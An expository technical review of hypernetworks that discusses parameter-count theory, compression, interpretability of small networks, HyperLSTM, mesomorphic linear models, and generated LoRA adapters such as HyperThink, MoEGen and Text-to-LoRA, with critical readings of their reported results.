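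The proof of Theorem 4, the modularity result, shows where the rest of the description goes. Galanti and Wolf start with a target architecture just large enough for any one task. They then prove that its weights can be chosen continuously, so that a small change in the task requires only a small change in the weights. This needs proof because many different sets of weights compute the same function, and the choice could jump between them. Once the weights vary continuously with I, a sufficiently large generator f can approximate the rule that assigns them. The target network in the example can have 100 parameters because the theorem puts no useful limit on the size of f.

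A smaller total requires the extra assumption in Theorem 5 that the weights for each task are a fixed linear transformation of a small number, w, of smooth features of I. The generator then computes these features, which depend only on the m₂ numbers in I, and turns them into N_g weights, which takes about w × N_g parameters. The parameter counts for handling I and x are therefore added, giving 1,000 + 100 in the example, whereas an arbitrary function of both would require multiplying them. Ha and colleagues' learned plane has a similar form, with the code in place of the features.

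Galanti and Wolf conclude that the whole hypernetwork can be smaller than a standard network "by orders of magnitude", but they compare the two on different sets of functions. The figure of 1,100 is for functions with the special structure, while the figure of 100,000 is for a network family that must approximate every smooth function. An ordinary network might also need fewer parameters if it only had to learn the structured functions. Without the extra assumption, their bound for the generator grows at the same rate as the one for an ordinary network.

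Their experiments resemble Theorem 4 more than Theorem 5. In one, g had 10,010 parameters and q had 110,010, while f and e had about a million each. With three or more layers in f and e, the hypernetwork had the lower error, and it kept improving as f became deeper, while the embedding method did not improve. The task suited hypernetworks because the correct answer was x multiplied by numbers computed from I, which is much like what a layer with generated weights computes. But the hypernetwork also did much better on a less tailored task, in which the networks received an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image with a rotated copy and had to choose the rotation angle from 12 options. In that test f and e were the same size, and g was about a tenth the size of q.

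The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but Galanti and Wolf acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee gradient descent will find them. They take the experiments, and the practical success of large generators with small target networks, as signs that it often does.

### Parameters and bits

Galanti and Wolf count parameters, not bits. Packing the numbers 123 and 456 into one parameter, 123456, halves the parameter count but stores the same number of digits. Earlier theory excluded such tricks by requiring the weights to change continuously with the function being approximated. Galanti and Wolf don't assume this in Theorem 1, but prove that, under their other assumptions, the weights can be chosen continuously for a large enough set of functions.

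Counting parameters and counting bits can even give opposite rankings. The ordinary MNIST kernel has about three times as many parameters as the generator. But if the kernel still worked with 8 bits per weight, it would take 100,352 bits, which is fewer than the generator takes at 32 bits per number.

### Compression as evidence of structure

The best argument that we learn something about a network from a short description of it starts with counting. There are fewer short descriptions than long strings, so fewer than one in 2^k strings of a given length can be shortened by more than k bits. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. If someone shortens a string by thousands of bits using a decoder chosen in advance, the string almost certainly has some regularity.

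Grünwald goes further and equates learning with finding regularities. His examples include a table of the heights from which an object was dropped and the times it took to land. A short way to write the table is to give the coefficients of the law of falling bodies, then the heights, then the small deviations of the measured times from the law. Here the compressed description contains the law. The general method, called minimum description length, chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

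L(H) + L(D|H)

where the first term is the length of the hypothesis and the second is the length of the data D when H is available to help encode them.

For hypernetworks, evidence of structure has to come from performance on the task. The MNIST kernel is compressible because Ha and colleagues restricted it to a plane, and any kernel on that plane, even a useless one, would be equally compressible. The evidence in this case is that the restricted kernel still worked.

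Listing the correct labels for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 photographs takes about 200,000 bits, since each is one of ten classes. As a description of those labels, the generated version of the wider network is more than 20 times as long, at 4.7 million bits with 32 bits per parameter. But the network can also label photographs that aren't on the list, which is a good reason to prefer it. Grünwald describes refined versions of the method that don't encode a hypothesis separately and that can be read as measures of how well a model predicts unseen data. A large network can do well by that measure.

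Compression also suggests that the generator is the most informative part of a hypernetwork to study, even though the code is far easier to read through. Grünwald and Vitányi discuss a way of dividing a description into a structural part, which holds the "meaning" of the data, and a random part. In a hypernetwork that makes many networks, the generator corresponds to the structural part because it holds what the networks have in common, while each code holds what sets one of them apart.

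A short description can still be unreadable. The shortest program for any object has almost no pattern left in it, because any pattern would let someone shorten it further. People understand programs partly through features such as repeated forms and descriptive names, which a perfect compressor would remove.

We may be unable to predict what a program will do even if it is short and written in plain language. For example, a few lines are enough to search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if one is found. A student can follow every step, but determining whether the program ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

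Small trained networks are harder still, because their steps are unclear. *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters from ARC, a research organisation that studies how to explain neural networks. One network, with 432 parameters, a tenth as many as the MNIST generator, reads ten numbers one at a time and picks the position of the second-largest with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC has put substantial effort into this network but doesn't fully understand it. The largest network in the collection that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still describes such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

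ARC sets a demanding standard for full understanding. An argument from the weights has to account for the network's accuracy, and the surprise that remains in the argument and the accuracy should total no more bits than the optimisation used to select the network. For a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers, ARC's explanation came to about 40 bits, more than half of them for the fact that two pairs of coefficients match to within one part in about 2,000.

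In the 432-parameter network, ARC has worked out roughly what five of the 16 hidden neurons compute. One tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. Others compute similar maxima but leave out a different number. This is useful because the maximum falls to the second-largest number only when the largest is left out. Most of the other 11 neurons have too many strong connections for ARC to separate their roles.

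ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand. It has 22 hidden neurons, which in the same design means 726 weights, and it is 99 per cent accurate. People understand this network even though it has more parameters than the trained one. Its description may still be shorter in bits. The weights in ARC's hand-built network for comparing two numbers are all 1 or −1, and if the 22-neuron network is similarly regular, a short program could print its weights.

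## Weights generated anew for every input

Ha and colleagues' recurrent networks, unlike their image classifiers, have no single set of weights that a researcher can study at length.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. In its basic form, the new state is

h_t = φ(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b)

where x_t is the current input, such as a letter, and h_{t−1} is the previous state. The function φ is often tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The matrices W_h and W_x and the offsets b are the same at every step.

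In a HyperRNN, a second, smaller recurrent network generates these weights. At each step it takes x_t and h_{t−1} as input, updates its own hidden state, and turns that state into three short codes, one for each of the two matrices and one for the offsets.

### A scaling factor for each row

The generator could build each matrix from templates, as in the image classifiers, but every template would be as large as the matrix. If the main network has 1,000 units, W_h has a million weights, and a code of four numbers needs four templates with four million weights in total. Ha and colleagues found that this took too much memory for real problems.

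They therefore store a single matrix and let the generator scale its rows:

h_t = φ(d_h ⊙ W_h h_{t−1} + d_x ⊙ W_x x_t + b_t)

Here d_h and d_x are lists with one scaling factor per unit, b_t is the list of offsets generated for this step, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The generator gets each list of factors by multiplying a code by a learned matrix. With 1,000 units and a code of four numbers, that matrix has only 4,000 entries.

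Each row of W_h contains the connections from the previous state into one unit. If a row is (2, −1) and the previous state is (0.5, 0.2), the unit receives 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. A scaling factor of 0.5 turns the row into (1, −0.5) and the sum into 0.4. The generator can weaken, strengthen or reverse all the connections in a row at once, but it can't change one of them relative to the others. It also can't set the 1,000 factors independently, since they all come from the same four numbers.

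Scaling a row of weights has the same effect as scaling the sum it produces. We can therefore describe a HyperRNN without mentioning generated weights, as one larger recurrent network in which some units multiply the signals going into others. The generator makes a new network for each step using the main network's latest state, so explaining how the system predicts the next letter requires explaining both parts together.

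### HyperLSTM and layer normalisation

Ha and colleagues experimented with the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, forgets and outputs. They call the version with generated scaling factors HyperLSTM. In two of the tests, models predicted the next character in Penn Treebank, a fairly small collection of English text, and in enwik8, 100 million characters of Wikipedia. The score is the average number of bits needed to encode each character using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

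| Data | Model | Bits per character | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | LSTM, 1,000 units | 1.312 | 4.25 million |
| Penn Treebank | LSTM, 1,250 units | 1.306 | 6.57 million |
| Penn Treebank | LSTM with layer normalisation | 1.267 | 4.26 million |
| Penn Treebank | HyperLSTM | 1.265 | 4.91 million |
| Penn Treebank | HyperLSTM with layer normalisation | 1.250 | 4.92 million |
| enwik8 | LSTM, 1,800 units | 1.470 | 14.81 million |
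| enwik8 | LSTM, 2,000 units | 1.461 | 18.06 million |
| enwik8 | LSTM with layer normalisation | 1.402 | 14.82 million |
| enwik8 | HyperLSTM | 1.391 | 18.71 million |
| enwik8 | HyperLSTM with layer normalisation | 1.353 | 18.78 million |

HyperLSTM clearly beats the ordinary LSTM, and its extra parameters don't explain the difference. On Penn Treebank, an LSTM with 1.7 million more parameters than HyperLSTM still did much worse.

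HyperLSTM's lead over layer normalisation was smaller. Layer normalisation is a standard technique that, at each step, subtracts the mean from the inputs to a layer's activation functions and divides by their standard deviation. HyperLSTM was ahead by only 0.002 bits on Penn Treebank and by 0.011 bits on enwik8, but on enwik8 it also had 26 per cent more parameters.

Layer normalisation and HyperLSTM both rescale what the units receive, and they score about the same. Ha and colleagues examined the hidden states of the trained networks for signs that the generator had learned its own version of normalisation. A tanh unit is saturated when its output is close to −1 or 1, where even a large change in its input makes almost no difference. Layer normalisation made the units less saturated than in an ordinary LSTM, but in HyperLSTM they were saturated most of the time. So the generator was rescaling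 in some other way.

A handwriting test supports this. The networks predicted pen strokes from 12,179 handwritten lines, and the score was again a loss, so lower is better. HyperLSTM scored −1,162, and a 900-unit LSTM with layer normalisation scored −1,096. Combining the two techniques gave −1,067, worse than either alone.

### When the weights change

Ha and colleagues also had HyperLSTM write a passage in the style of Wikipedia and plotted, under each character, how much four of its weight matrices changed. The weights changed little in the middle of words such as "Europeans" and "reservation". The large changes came mostly between words and sometimes at brackets. In the handwriting test the weights changed in sudden jumps, many of them between words and some between letters.

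These plots show when the generator acts, but not what it responds to. Letters are hard to predict just after a space and easy to predict near the end of a long word. The generator might be responding to the space, to uncertainty about the next letter, or to the need to discard information about the previous word, and all three would produce much the same plot.

The plots also don't show what the changes do. The plotted value is the overall size of the change in a matrix, so it doesn't show which rows changed or whether their scaling factors rose or fell. Two equally large changes could have opposite effects. A researcher could learn more by holding the scaling factors constant across a space and checking which predictions got worse. The histograms of hidden states are similarly limited. A saturated unit behaves rather like a switch, but the histograms don't show what it controls.

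### A linear model for each input

A HyperLSTM generates a network too complicated to read, but a generator could instead produce a model simple enough for a person to check on paper. The usual candidate is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A bank's model might add points for income and subtract points for debt. However, a linear model applies the same weights to everyone and often predicts less accurately than a deep network.

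Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, use a deep hypernetwork to write a new linear model for every input. "Mesomorphic" is a term from chemistry for an intermediate phase of matter, such as a liquid crystal, and they chose it because their networks are both deep and linear. For an input x with M features, the prediction is

f(x) = w_0(x) + w_1(x)x_1 + … + w_M(x)x_M

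The hypernetwork reads x and outputs all the weights, including the intercept w_0. For classification among several classes, it outputs a separate set of weights for each class. It is trained end-to-end, with an added penalty on the absolute size of these weights meant to keep most of them near zero.

The self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) had already used a hypernetwork to generate local models, according to Kadra and colleagues, but they relied on prototype examples learned by an encoder. A mesomorphic network applies its weights directly to the original features, such as a person's age.

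Kadra and colleagues tested mesomorphic networks on 35 classification datasets of 690 to 539,383 rows. They scored each model by how reliably it ranked positive cases above negative ones. Mesomorphic networks did significantly better than logistic regression (a linear model with one fixed set of weights) and decision trees. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of an ordinary deep network of the same design or those of CatBoost, a strong method based on many decision trees.

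Kadra and colleagues explain a prediction by reporting w_m(x)x_m as the contribution of feature m. They compared these contributions with the output of methods such as SHAP, which estimates each feature's importance by querying a trained model many times. The comparison used five measures on three synthetic datasets. Mesomorphic networks came first or tied for first in seven of the 15 cases, as did Kernel SHAP, a variant of SHAP. Mesomorphic networks were also thousands of times faster than SHAP applied to the same type of network.

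Mesomorphic networks had more mixed results on non-linear data. One measure, faithfulness, is roughly how well the importance assigned to each feature matches the effect of removing it. The networks scored 0.987 on the linear dataset and 0.621 on a non-linear one, where Kernel SHAP scored 0.970.

The contribution w_m(x)x_m is the amount by which the prediction would fall if feature m were set to zero and the weights were held fixed. But the hypernetwork would generate a different linear model for the changed input. An applicant who asks what would have happened with no debt needs the prediction from that second model.

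A linear model is also readable only if its inputs mean something to the reader. *ECG-IMN* (2026) applies the method to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity through 12 leads. With 1,000 samples per lead, an input consists of 12,000 voltages, each from one lead at one moment. A doctor can interpret a large weight on a patient's age, but would have to view thousands of these voltages' weights together as a picture to learn anything from them.

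### Why linear form explains nothing by itself

Any function at all can be written as a linear model whose weights depend on the input. Take any function f, however complicated, and define

w(x) = f(x) · x / ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. Then for every x other than zero,

w(x) · x = f(x) · (x · x) / ‖x‖² = f(x)

Writing the prediction as a weighted sum of the features does not make f any simpler. Feature m contributes f(x)·x_m²/‖x‖², so its share of the prediction is proportional to x_m². These shares would be the same for any other function, so they contain no information about how f works.

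If the model has an intercept, as mesomorphic networks do, the hypernetwork can set every feature weight to zero and put the whole prediction into w_0(x). This trick is even simpler and also works when x is zero.

The weights have this freedom because they only have to satisfy one equation for each input. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the function y = x_1 + 3x_2 at the point (2, 4), where y is 14. The natural weights are (1, 3), but (7, 0) also gives 14, and those weights would suggest that the second feature has no effect. The formula above gives a third answer, (1.4, 2.8).

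Training can produce such weights. Hammer and colleagues trained a mesomorphic network on slightly noisy data from the function 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 and examined the weights at one test point. They also trained a version with an extra penalty.

| | True value | Original network | With extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Weight of x_1 | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
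| Weight of x_2 | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Mean squared error on test data | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The original network predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, but a person reading its weights would conclude that neither feature mattered at this point. The penalty on the size of the weights, which was supposed to make the model easier to read, is partly responsible. The true values add up to 2.54 and the network's weights, ignoring signs, to only 0.61, so the misleading weights receive about a quarter of the penalty that the true values would.

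This is one point from one training run, and the collapse does not always happen. With a different hypernetwork, the original method gave weights of 0.49 and 0.70 at the same point, which are too low but reasonable. However, that network's error was almost four times as high.

The proof depends on the generator receiving the same features that the linear model uses. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2026) describes a system that chooses which measurement to take next, for instance for a patient. Its hypernetwork receives only a list of which features are available, and the generated classifier receives their values. If that classifier were linear, all patients with the same measurements available would have the same weights, and the proof's construction would not work. But the classifier receives the features only after another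 trained network has compressed them, so its weights don't correspond to individual measurements.

### Requiring the weights to match the slope

One way to rule out arbitrary weights is to require that similar inputs get similar weights. Kadra and colleagues claim that mesomorphic networks learn to do this without the requirement. They tested the claim by applying the linear model generated for one point to the points around it. The model correctly classified 84 per cent of the ten nearest points from each class, and 77 per cent of the nearest 200.

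This condition is too weak to exclude the vacuous formula. In the example above, moving from (2, 4) to (2.1, 4) changes the formula's weights from (1.40, 2.80) to (1.45, 2.76). They change smoothly but are still far from (1, 3). In general, the formula's weights are smooth whenever f is, except when the input is near zero.

A stronger condition is that each weight should equal the slope of the prediction, meaning the rate at which f changes when that feature changes slightly. By the product rule, the slope for feature j is

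∂f/∂x_j = w_j(x) + ∂w_0/∂x_j + Σ_m x_m · ∂w_m/∂x_j

The first term is the effect of changing the feature with the weights fixed. The remaining terms are the effect of the hypernetwork changing the weights in response. If these terms add up to zero, the weight equals the slope, and the linear model correctly gives the effect of small changes to the feature.

Hammer and colleagues consider penalising the squared difference between the weights and the slopes. At the point (2, 4), where the slopes are 1 and 3, the penalty would be 6² + 3² = 45 for the weights (7, 0) and zero for the natural weights. But they point out that slopes can fluctuate a lot over tiny distances in a deep network, and that including them in the loss means computing derivatives of derivatives, which takes a lot of memory.

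They propose a substitute that needs less computation, called local fidelity regularisation. For each training point, the method picks a nearby point of the same class and then a random point on the line between the two. It penalises the difference between the full network's output at the random point and the prediction there of the linear model generated for the training point. This is the extra penalty in the table above, where it recovered the true slopes almost exactly.

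On the synthetic datasets that Kadra and colleagues used, the penalty greatly reduced the error in the slopes. On the dataset with a step-like function, the error fell from 3.95 to 0.13. But this measure is very close to what the penalty trains the network to minimise. On the same dataset, faithfulness went from 0.76 to 0.72, a change within the margin of error, and another measure of how features rank in importance rose from 0.34 to 0.81.

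Correct slopes alone explain little about the network. Any differentiable function satisfies the slope condition if the hypernetwork sets w(x) to the slopes and puts the rest of the prediction in the intercept. The linear model is then the tangent plane, the flat surface that touches f at x. Every smooth deep network has a tangent plane at every point, which doesn't make the network easier to understand. The local fidelity penalty goes somewhat further by discouraging f from curving much between neighbouring points.

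Slopes can also fail to show what decided a case. If a bank grants a loan whenever income is above £30,000, a small change in income makes no difference to an applicant with £40,000. The correct slope is therefore zero, even though only income mattered. The neighbouring points wouldn't reveal income's role either, because the method chooses them from the same class, so all of those applicants got the loan too.

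Correlated features are another difficulty. If two features are always equal in the data, they are also equal at every point on the lines between data points. Weights of (1, 3) and (4, 0) then give the same prediction everywhere the penalty applies, so the penalty can't determine how to divide the effect between the two features.

It is also uncertain whether people need these models, since a fixed one may do as well. Hammer and colleagues compared several methods on seven real datasets, chosen because standard methods do relatively badly on them. Mesomorphic networks averaged 0.818 with the new penalty and 0.808 without it. Logistic regression scored 0.820, and a person has to read its weights only once. Kadra and colleagues found that mesomorphic networks clearly outperformed logistic regression on their larger collection, so the answer probably depends on the data.

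Any real advantage comes from giving different inputs different weights. Suppose debt counts heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another. Each applicant can read the linear model used to decide their case, but the reason the two models differ is in the deep hypernetwork, which is as opaque as the network it was meant to replace.

### HyperThink: one update for each question

Several systems from 2026 generate an update to a language model for each question it receives. *HyperThink* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this to save time. Many language models now write a long "thinking trace" before they answer, which improves their answers but makes them slow. HyperThink adjusts the model once, based on the question, and the model then writes a short worked solution without the trace.

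HyperThink changes only biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results whatever the input is. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, it changes 90,122 biases in the last eight layers, or 0.015 per cent of the model's 600 million parameters. The shift stays the same for the whole answer, whereas a HyperLSTM changes its weights at every character.

A frozen text encoder, as large as the model being adapted, first turns the question into vectors. A small transformer combines these with one learned vector for each of the eight layers. It produces eight new vectors, and a quantised decoder replaces each with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of 256 possibilities for that layer. The decoder turns each chosen entry into a shift of that layer's biases, about 11,000 numbers.

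Each choice among 256 entries takes 8 bits, so eight choices take 64 bits and allow 2⁶⁴ possible updates, or about 18 billion billion. But these are all combinations of 8 × 256 = 2,048 single-layer patterns, few enough for researchers to examine one by one.

To create training data, Kim and colleagues had the base model answer questions with its thinking trace and kept the correct answers. They then trained the hypernetwork so that the adjusted model would write the same solutions without the trace. Another term in the loss favors using all the codebook entries about equally often.

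The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B after training on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. MATH-500 is a harder set of mathematics problems that the hypernetwork was not trained on.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking trace, no adjustment | 58.82% | 46.84% |
| One bias shift for all questions | 60.88% | 45.56% |
| Separate shift for each question, no codebook | 59.74% | 43.32% |
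| HyperThink | 61.06% | 48.76% |
| Full thinking trace | 73.81% | 52.64% |

On GSM8K, a single shift shared by all questions does almost as well as HyperThink, which generates a separate shift for each question. HyperThink's lead is larger on MATH-500, at 3.2 points. This lead depends on the codebook, without which separate shifts do worse than a shared one. The codebook barely changes accuracy on the training questions (67.53 per cent against 67.44), so it seems to help by preventing overfitting.

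The results are mixed for larger models. SmolLM3-3B's accuracy rose from 74.81 to 84.75 per cent on GSM8K but fell from 70.20 to 67.36 per cent on MATH-500. On all four general reasoning tests, Olmo-3-7B-Think was less accurate with HyperThink than without a thinking trace, though it needed less computation.

### Has anyone interpreted the codes?

Kim and colleagues describe the codebook entries as reusable "reasoning prototypes". For three entries, they listed the MATH-500 problems that led HyperThink to choose each one. The first entry was used mainly for algebra and number theory, and its problems often contained words such as "log" and "equation". The second was used mainly for probability and the third for precalculus.

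This is evidence that the entries are connected to the subject of a question, but it doesn't show that they represent ways of reasoning. The text encoder probably gives similar vectors to questions on the same subject, and the decoder replaces similar vectors with the same entry. So we would expect some sorting by subject even if the resulting shifts all had much the same effect on the model, or had effects unrelated to the subject.

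To find out what an entry does, researchers would have to change it and observe the model. They could have the model use the algebra entry on a probability question and see whether the solution goes wrong, and at which step. They could then trace which units the shifted biases switch on or off. Nobody appears to have published such a test for these three entries or the other 2,045. At present, a person who knows the entry for a question can guess the question's subject, but that is usually obvious from the question itself.

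HyperThink also replaces the readable thinking trace with 64 bits, and there is no dictionary to translate them. In one example that Kim and colleagues print, the trace works out a teacher's salary, checks the multiplication another way and confirms the total. The user still gets the short worked solution from HyperThink.

### Updates that are mixed or sampled

A codebook is one way to limit the possible updates. *MoEGen* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead generates LoRA adapters from eight codes of 32 numbers each. For each adapted matrix, a small network called a router takes an encoding of the prompt, selects two codes and assigns each a mixing proportion. A shared hypernetwork turns each selected code into a version of the factor A, and the system mixes the two versions in those proportions. The factor B is trained in the ordinary way and stays the same for every prompt.

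In Zeng and colleagues' formulas, the hypernetwork receives only a code and a set of learned coordinates that identify the position in the matrix, and neither depends on the prompt. After training, an engineer could therefore compute all eight versions of A for every adapted matrix, save them and delete the hypernetwork. The prompt only affects which two versions are used and in what proportions, although Zeng and colleagues present this as generating parameters for each input.

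This makes MoEGen easier to study than most generators of this kind, because researchers can save and compare the adapters. The eight codes contain only 256 numbers in total, whereas for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the coordinates take 131,072 numbers and B takes 262,144.

With Llama-3-8B, MoEGen averaged 87.9 per cent on eight tests of commonsense reasoning, against 80.8 per cent for ordinary LoRA. A method that stores several complete adapters and chooses among them reached 86.7 per cent with more than twice as many trained parameters. MoEGen also amounts to a choice among stored adapters, so its advantage over that method can't come from producing a wider range of adapters. It may come from the sharing between them or from how the router processes the prompt.

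Khan, Ramji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* that several different updates may lead to a good answer for the same prompt, and that a hypernetwork that must output only one may produce an average that resembles none of them. Their hypernetwork therefore outputs a mean and a spread for each number in a LoRA adapter. The system can draw several adapters for the same question, let each adapted model answer, and take a majority vote.

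Khan and colleagues report that performance improves as the system draws more adapters. But if many different adapters lead to the same answer, much of the detail in any one of them is accidental, so studying a single adapter may not explain the answer. A researcher would have to find what the successful adapters share and the unsuccessful ones lack.

Some of what the generated updates share may have little to do with the particular question. Khan and colleagues combined the distributions generated for one group of questions and applied the result to other questions from the same field, without running the hypernetwork again. The adapted model still did well. To that extent, the update depends on the type of question, and an engineer could generate one adapter for the whole task.

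## Adapters generated from a task description

A generator can produce a single adapter for a whole task from a description of that task in ordinary words. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system from Sakana AI. A user types a sentence or two about a task, such as solving arithmetic word problems, and the system generates a LoRA adapter without needing any examples. Unlike a learned code, the description means the same thing to everyone who reads it, so it has a better chance of explaining the adapter.

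Earlier systems had also generated adapters from descriptions. Hypter, introduced in *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021), generated small extra layers for a language model. The language model also received the description with every input, so the generated layers weren't its only source of information about the task. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues built HyperLoRA, which generated adapters for English dialects from an input that relied on experts' analysis. Charakorn and colleagues point out that it covered only five dialects, one of them absent from training. TAGI, introduced in *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024), used separately trained LoRA adapters as targets for the generated ones, including 60 for one collection of tasks. Its hypernetwork was also trained on ordinary text. The hypernetwork received one part of a passage, the language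 model received another, and the adapted model had to predict a third.

### From a sentence to 3.4 million weights

In the main Text-to-LoRA experiments, the base model is Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The adapters change the query and value attention matrices in each layer, at rank 8. For a query matrix, which is 4,096 by 4,096, the factors A and B hold 65,536 numbers. A value matrix has only 1,024 outputs, so its factors hold 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 40,960. The size of the complete adapter is therefore

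32 × (65,536 + 40,960) = 3,407,872

A frozen text encoder turns the description into 1,024 numbers, and a learned layer reduces these to 64. The generator appends 32 learned numbers that identify the layer and 32 that identify the type of matrix. A small network turns these 128 numbers into 512, and a final linear layer, the output head, turns the 512 into weights. The generator does this for all 64 matrices in one batch, using the same 64 numbers from the description for each matrix.

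The description can therefore affect the adapter only through those 64 numbers. Everything else that determines the 3.4 million weights is already in the generator before the user writes the description.

Charakorn and colleagues built three versions of the generator, L, M and S, which differ mainly in how many weights the output head produces at a time. When the head produces only part of a matrix's factors, additional learned embeddings specify which part. In the largest version, the head has about 99 per cent of the generator's parameters.

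| Version | What the head produces at a time | Generator parameters | Adapter weights generated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Both A and B | 55,252,992 | 3,407,872 | 16.2 |
| M | Either A or B | 34,282,240 | 3,407,872 | 10.1 |
| S | One of the eight rows of A or columns of B | 4,923,392 | 3,407,872 | 1.4 |

Even S is larger than one adapter. But separate adapters for the 479 training tasks would have 1.63 billion numbers in total, 30 times as many as L and about 330 times as many as S. These figures exclude the text encoder.

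Charakorn and colleagues estimate that generating an adapter and answering one question takes about a fifth of the computation the base model needs to answer with three worked examples in its prompt.

### Copying nine known adapters

Charakorn and colleagues tried both reconstruction and end-to-end training. For reconstruction, they trained an ordinary LoRA adapter for each of nine benchmarks, including school science questions, arithmetic problems and Python programming. They then trained the generator to reproduce these adapters, using the absolute difference between generated and trained weights as the loss.

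The base model averages 57.8 on the nine benchmarks, and the original adapters raise this to 73.3. The generated copies do about as well.

| Input to the generator | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 73.3 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Task number | 73.4 | 73.4 | 73.0 |

For the second row, Charakorn and colleagues replaced each description with a code made of a single 1 and eight zeros, which is equivalent to numbering the tasks from one to nine. The numbers contain no information about what the tasks involve, but they work as well as the descriptions. In this experiment, the description is therefore only a label for choosing among nine adapters, which takes just over three bits of information.

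Only S is smaller than the nine adapters it reproduces, which have 30.7 million numbers in total. L and M are larger, although Charakorn and colleagues describe reproducing the adapters as compression. The copies from S are less exact, which sometimes helps. On PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, the original adapter had overfitted and scored 69.9, below the base model's 72.8, but the copy from S scored 84.2. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the copy from S scored 76.7, below the original adapter's 85.0.

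When Charakorn and colleagues increased the number of adapters from 16 to 479, the copies became less exact and their performance fell to about 65 per cent of the originals'.

### Tasks outside the training set

For end-to-end training, Charakorn and colleagues used 479 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks. They trained with 128 descriptions of each task, written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini. They tested on ten benchmarks that were not among the training tasks, but they note that most of these are multiple-choice tests, like many of the training tasks.

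| Method | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Base model | 55.8 |
| Base model with the description in its prompt | 60.6 |
| Base model with three examples in its prompt | 61.0 |
| One LoRA adapter trained on all the tasks | 66.3 |
| Text-to-LoRA, S | 65.9 |
| Text-to-LoRA, M | 67.5 |
| Text-to-LoRA, L | 67.7 |

The most informative comparison is with the single adapter trained on all the tasks, which receives no description and is the same for every benchmark. It gains 10.5 points over the base model and L gains 11.9, so the single adapter achieves nearly nine-tenths of L's improvement without a task description. The difference is also small with other base models: the single adapter scored 76.5 and Text-to-LoRA 76.9 with Llama-3.1-8B, and 65.2 and 66.4 with Gemma-2-2B.

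Adapters generated from a task description also did little better than adapters generated from each test question. Charakorn and colleagues tested the question-based approach with a version of an earlier method, Hyperdecoders, and it averaged 67.3.

Adapters trained directly on the benchmarks still scored higher. They averaged 75.8 on the eight benchmarks for which Charakorn and colleagues average both methods, compared with 73.9 for L. The gap was wider on arithmetic problems, where they scored 53.5 and L scored 45.8.

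More training tasks helped the two larger versions of the generator.

| Training tasks | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 64.7 |
| 128 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 65.8 |
| 256 | 67.4 | 66.9 | 65.9 |
| 479 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 65.2 |

Charakorn and colleagues trained for longer when they used more tasks, from at most 160,000 steps to a million, so the table shows the combined effect of more tasks and more training. When they kept the number of steps roughly constant, M still rose to 67.1, but L peaked at 67.5 with 256 tasks and fell to 66.6 with 479. They suggest that S stops improving because it is too small.

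Reconstruction training generalised poorly to new tasks. After about ten hours of training each, generators trained by reconstruction averaged 61.8 on the ten benchmarks and those trained end-to-end averaged 66.3. The reconstruction-trained generators scored only slightly higher than the base model with the description in its prompt.

To find out why, Charakorn and colleagues compared adapters trained on the 479 tasks with adapters trained on three of the benchmarks. Adapters whose tasks had similar descriptions tended to perform better on each other's tasks, but the similarity of the descriptions had a correlation of about zero with the similarity of the adapters' weights.

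One reason is that different factors A and B can have the same product. When Charakorn and colleagues compared the products instead of the factors, they found correlations between 0.17 and 0.38. However, training the generator to reproduce the products did not improve its results on new tasks. The weights of an ordinary adapter seem to contain a lot of accidental detail. A generator can memorise this detail for the adapters in its training set, but it cannot infer it from the description of a new task.

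### Reworded, mismatched and random descriptions

Charakorn and colleagues also gave the generators that had learned to copy the nine benchmark adapters descriptions that did not match the task.

| Description | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 73.3 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Same task, new wording | 73.6 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| Taken from a different task | 49.1 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Random text | 68.2 | 68.5 | 53.9 |

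Rewording the description made little difference, except that M lost about three points. A description from a different task lowered the score below the base model's 57.8 in all three versions, so the generator does respond to what the description is about. On their conference poster, Charakorn and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the generated adapters are specialised.

The results with random text are harder to reconcile with this reading. Given inputs such as a list of unrelated words ("dogs;cats;bananas;") or a row of the letter g, L and M still generated adapters that scored more than ten points above the base model, about two-thirds of the gain from a correct description.

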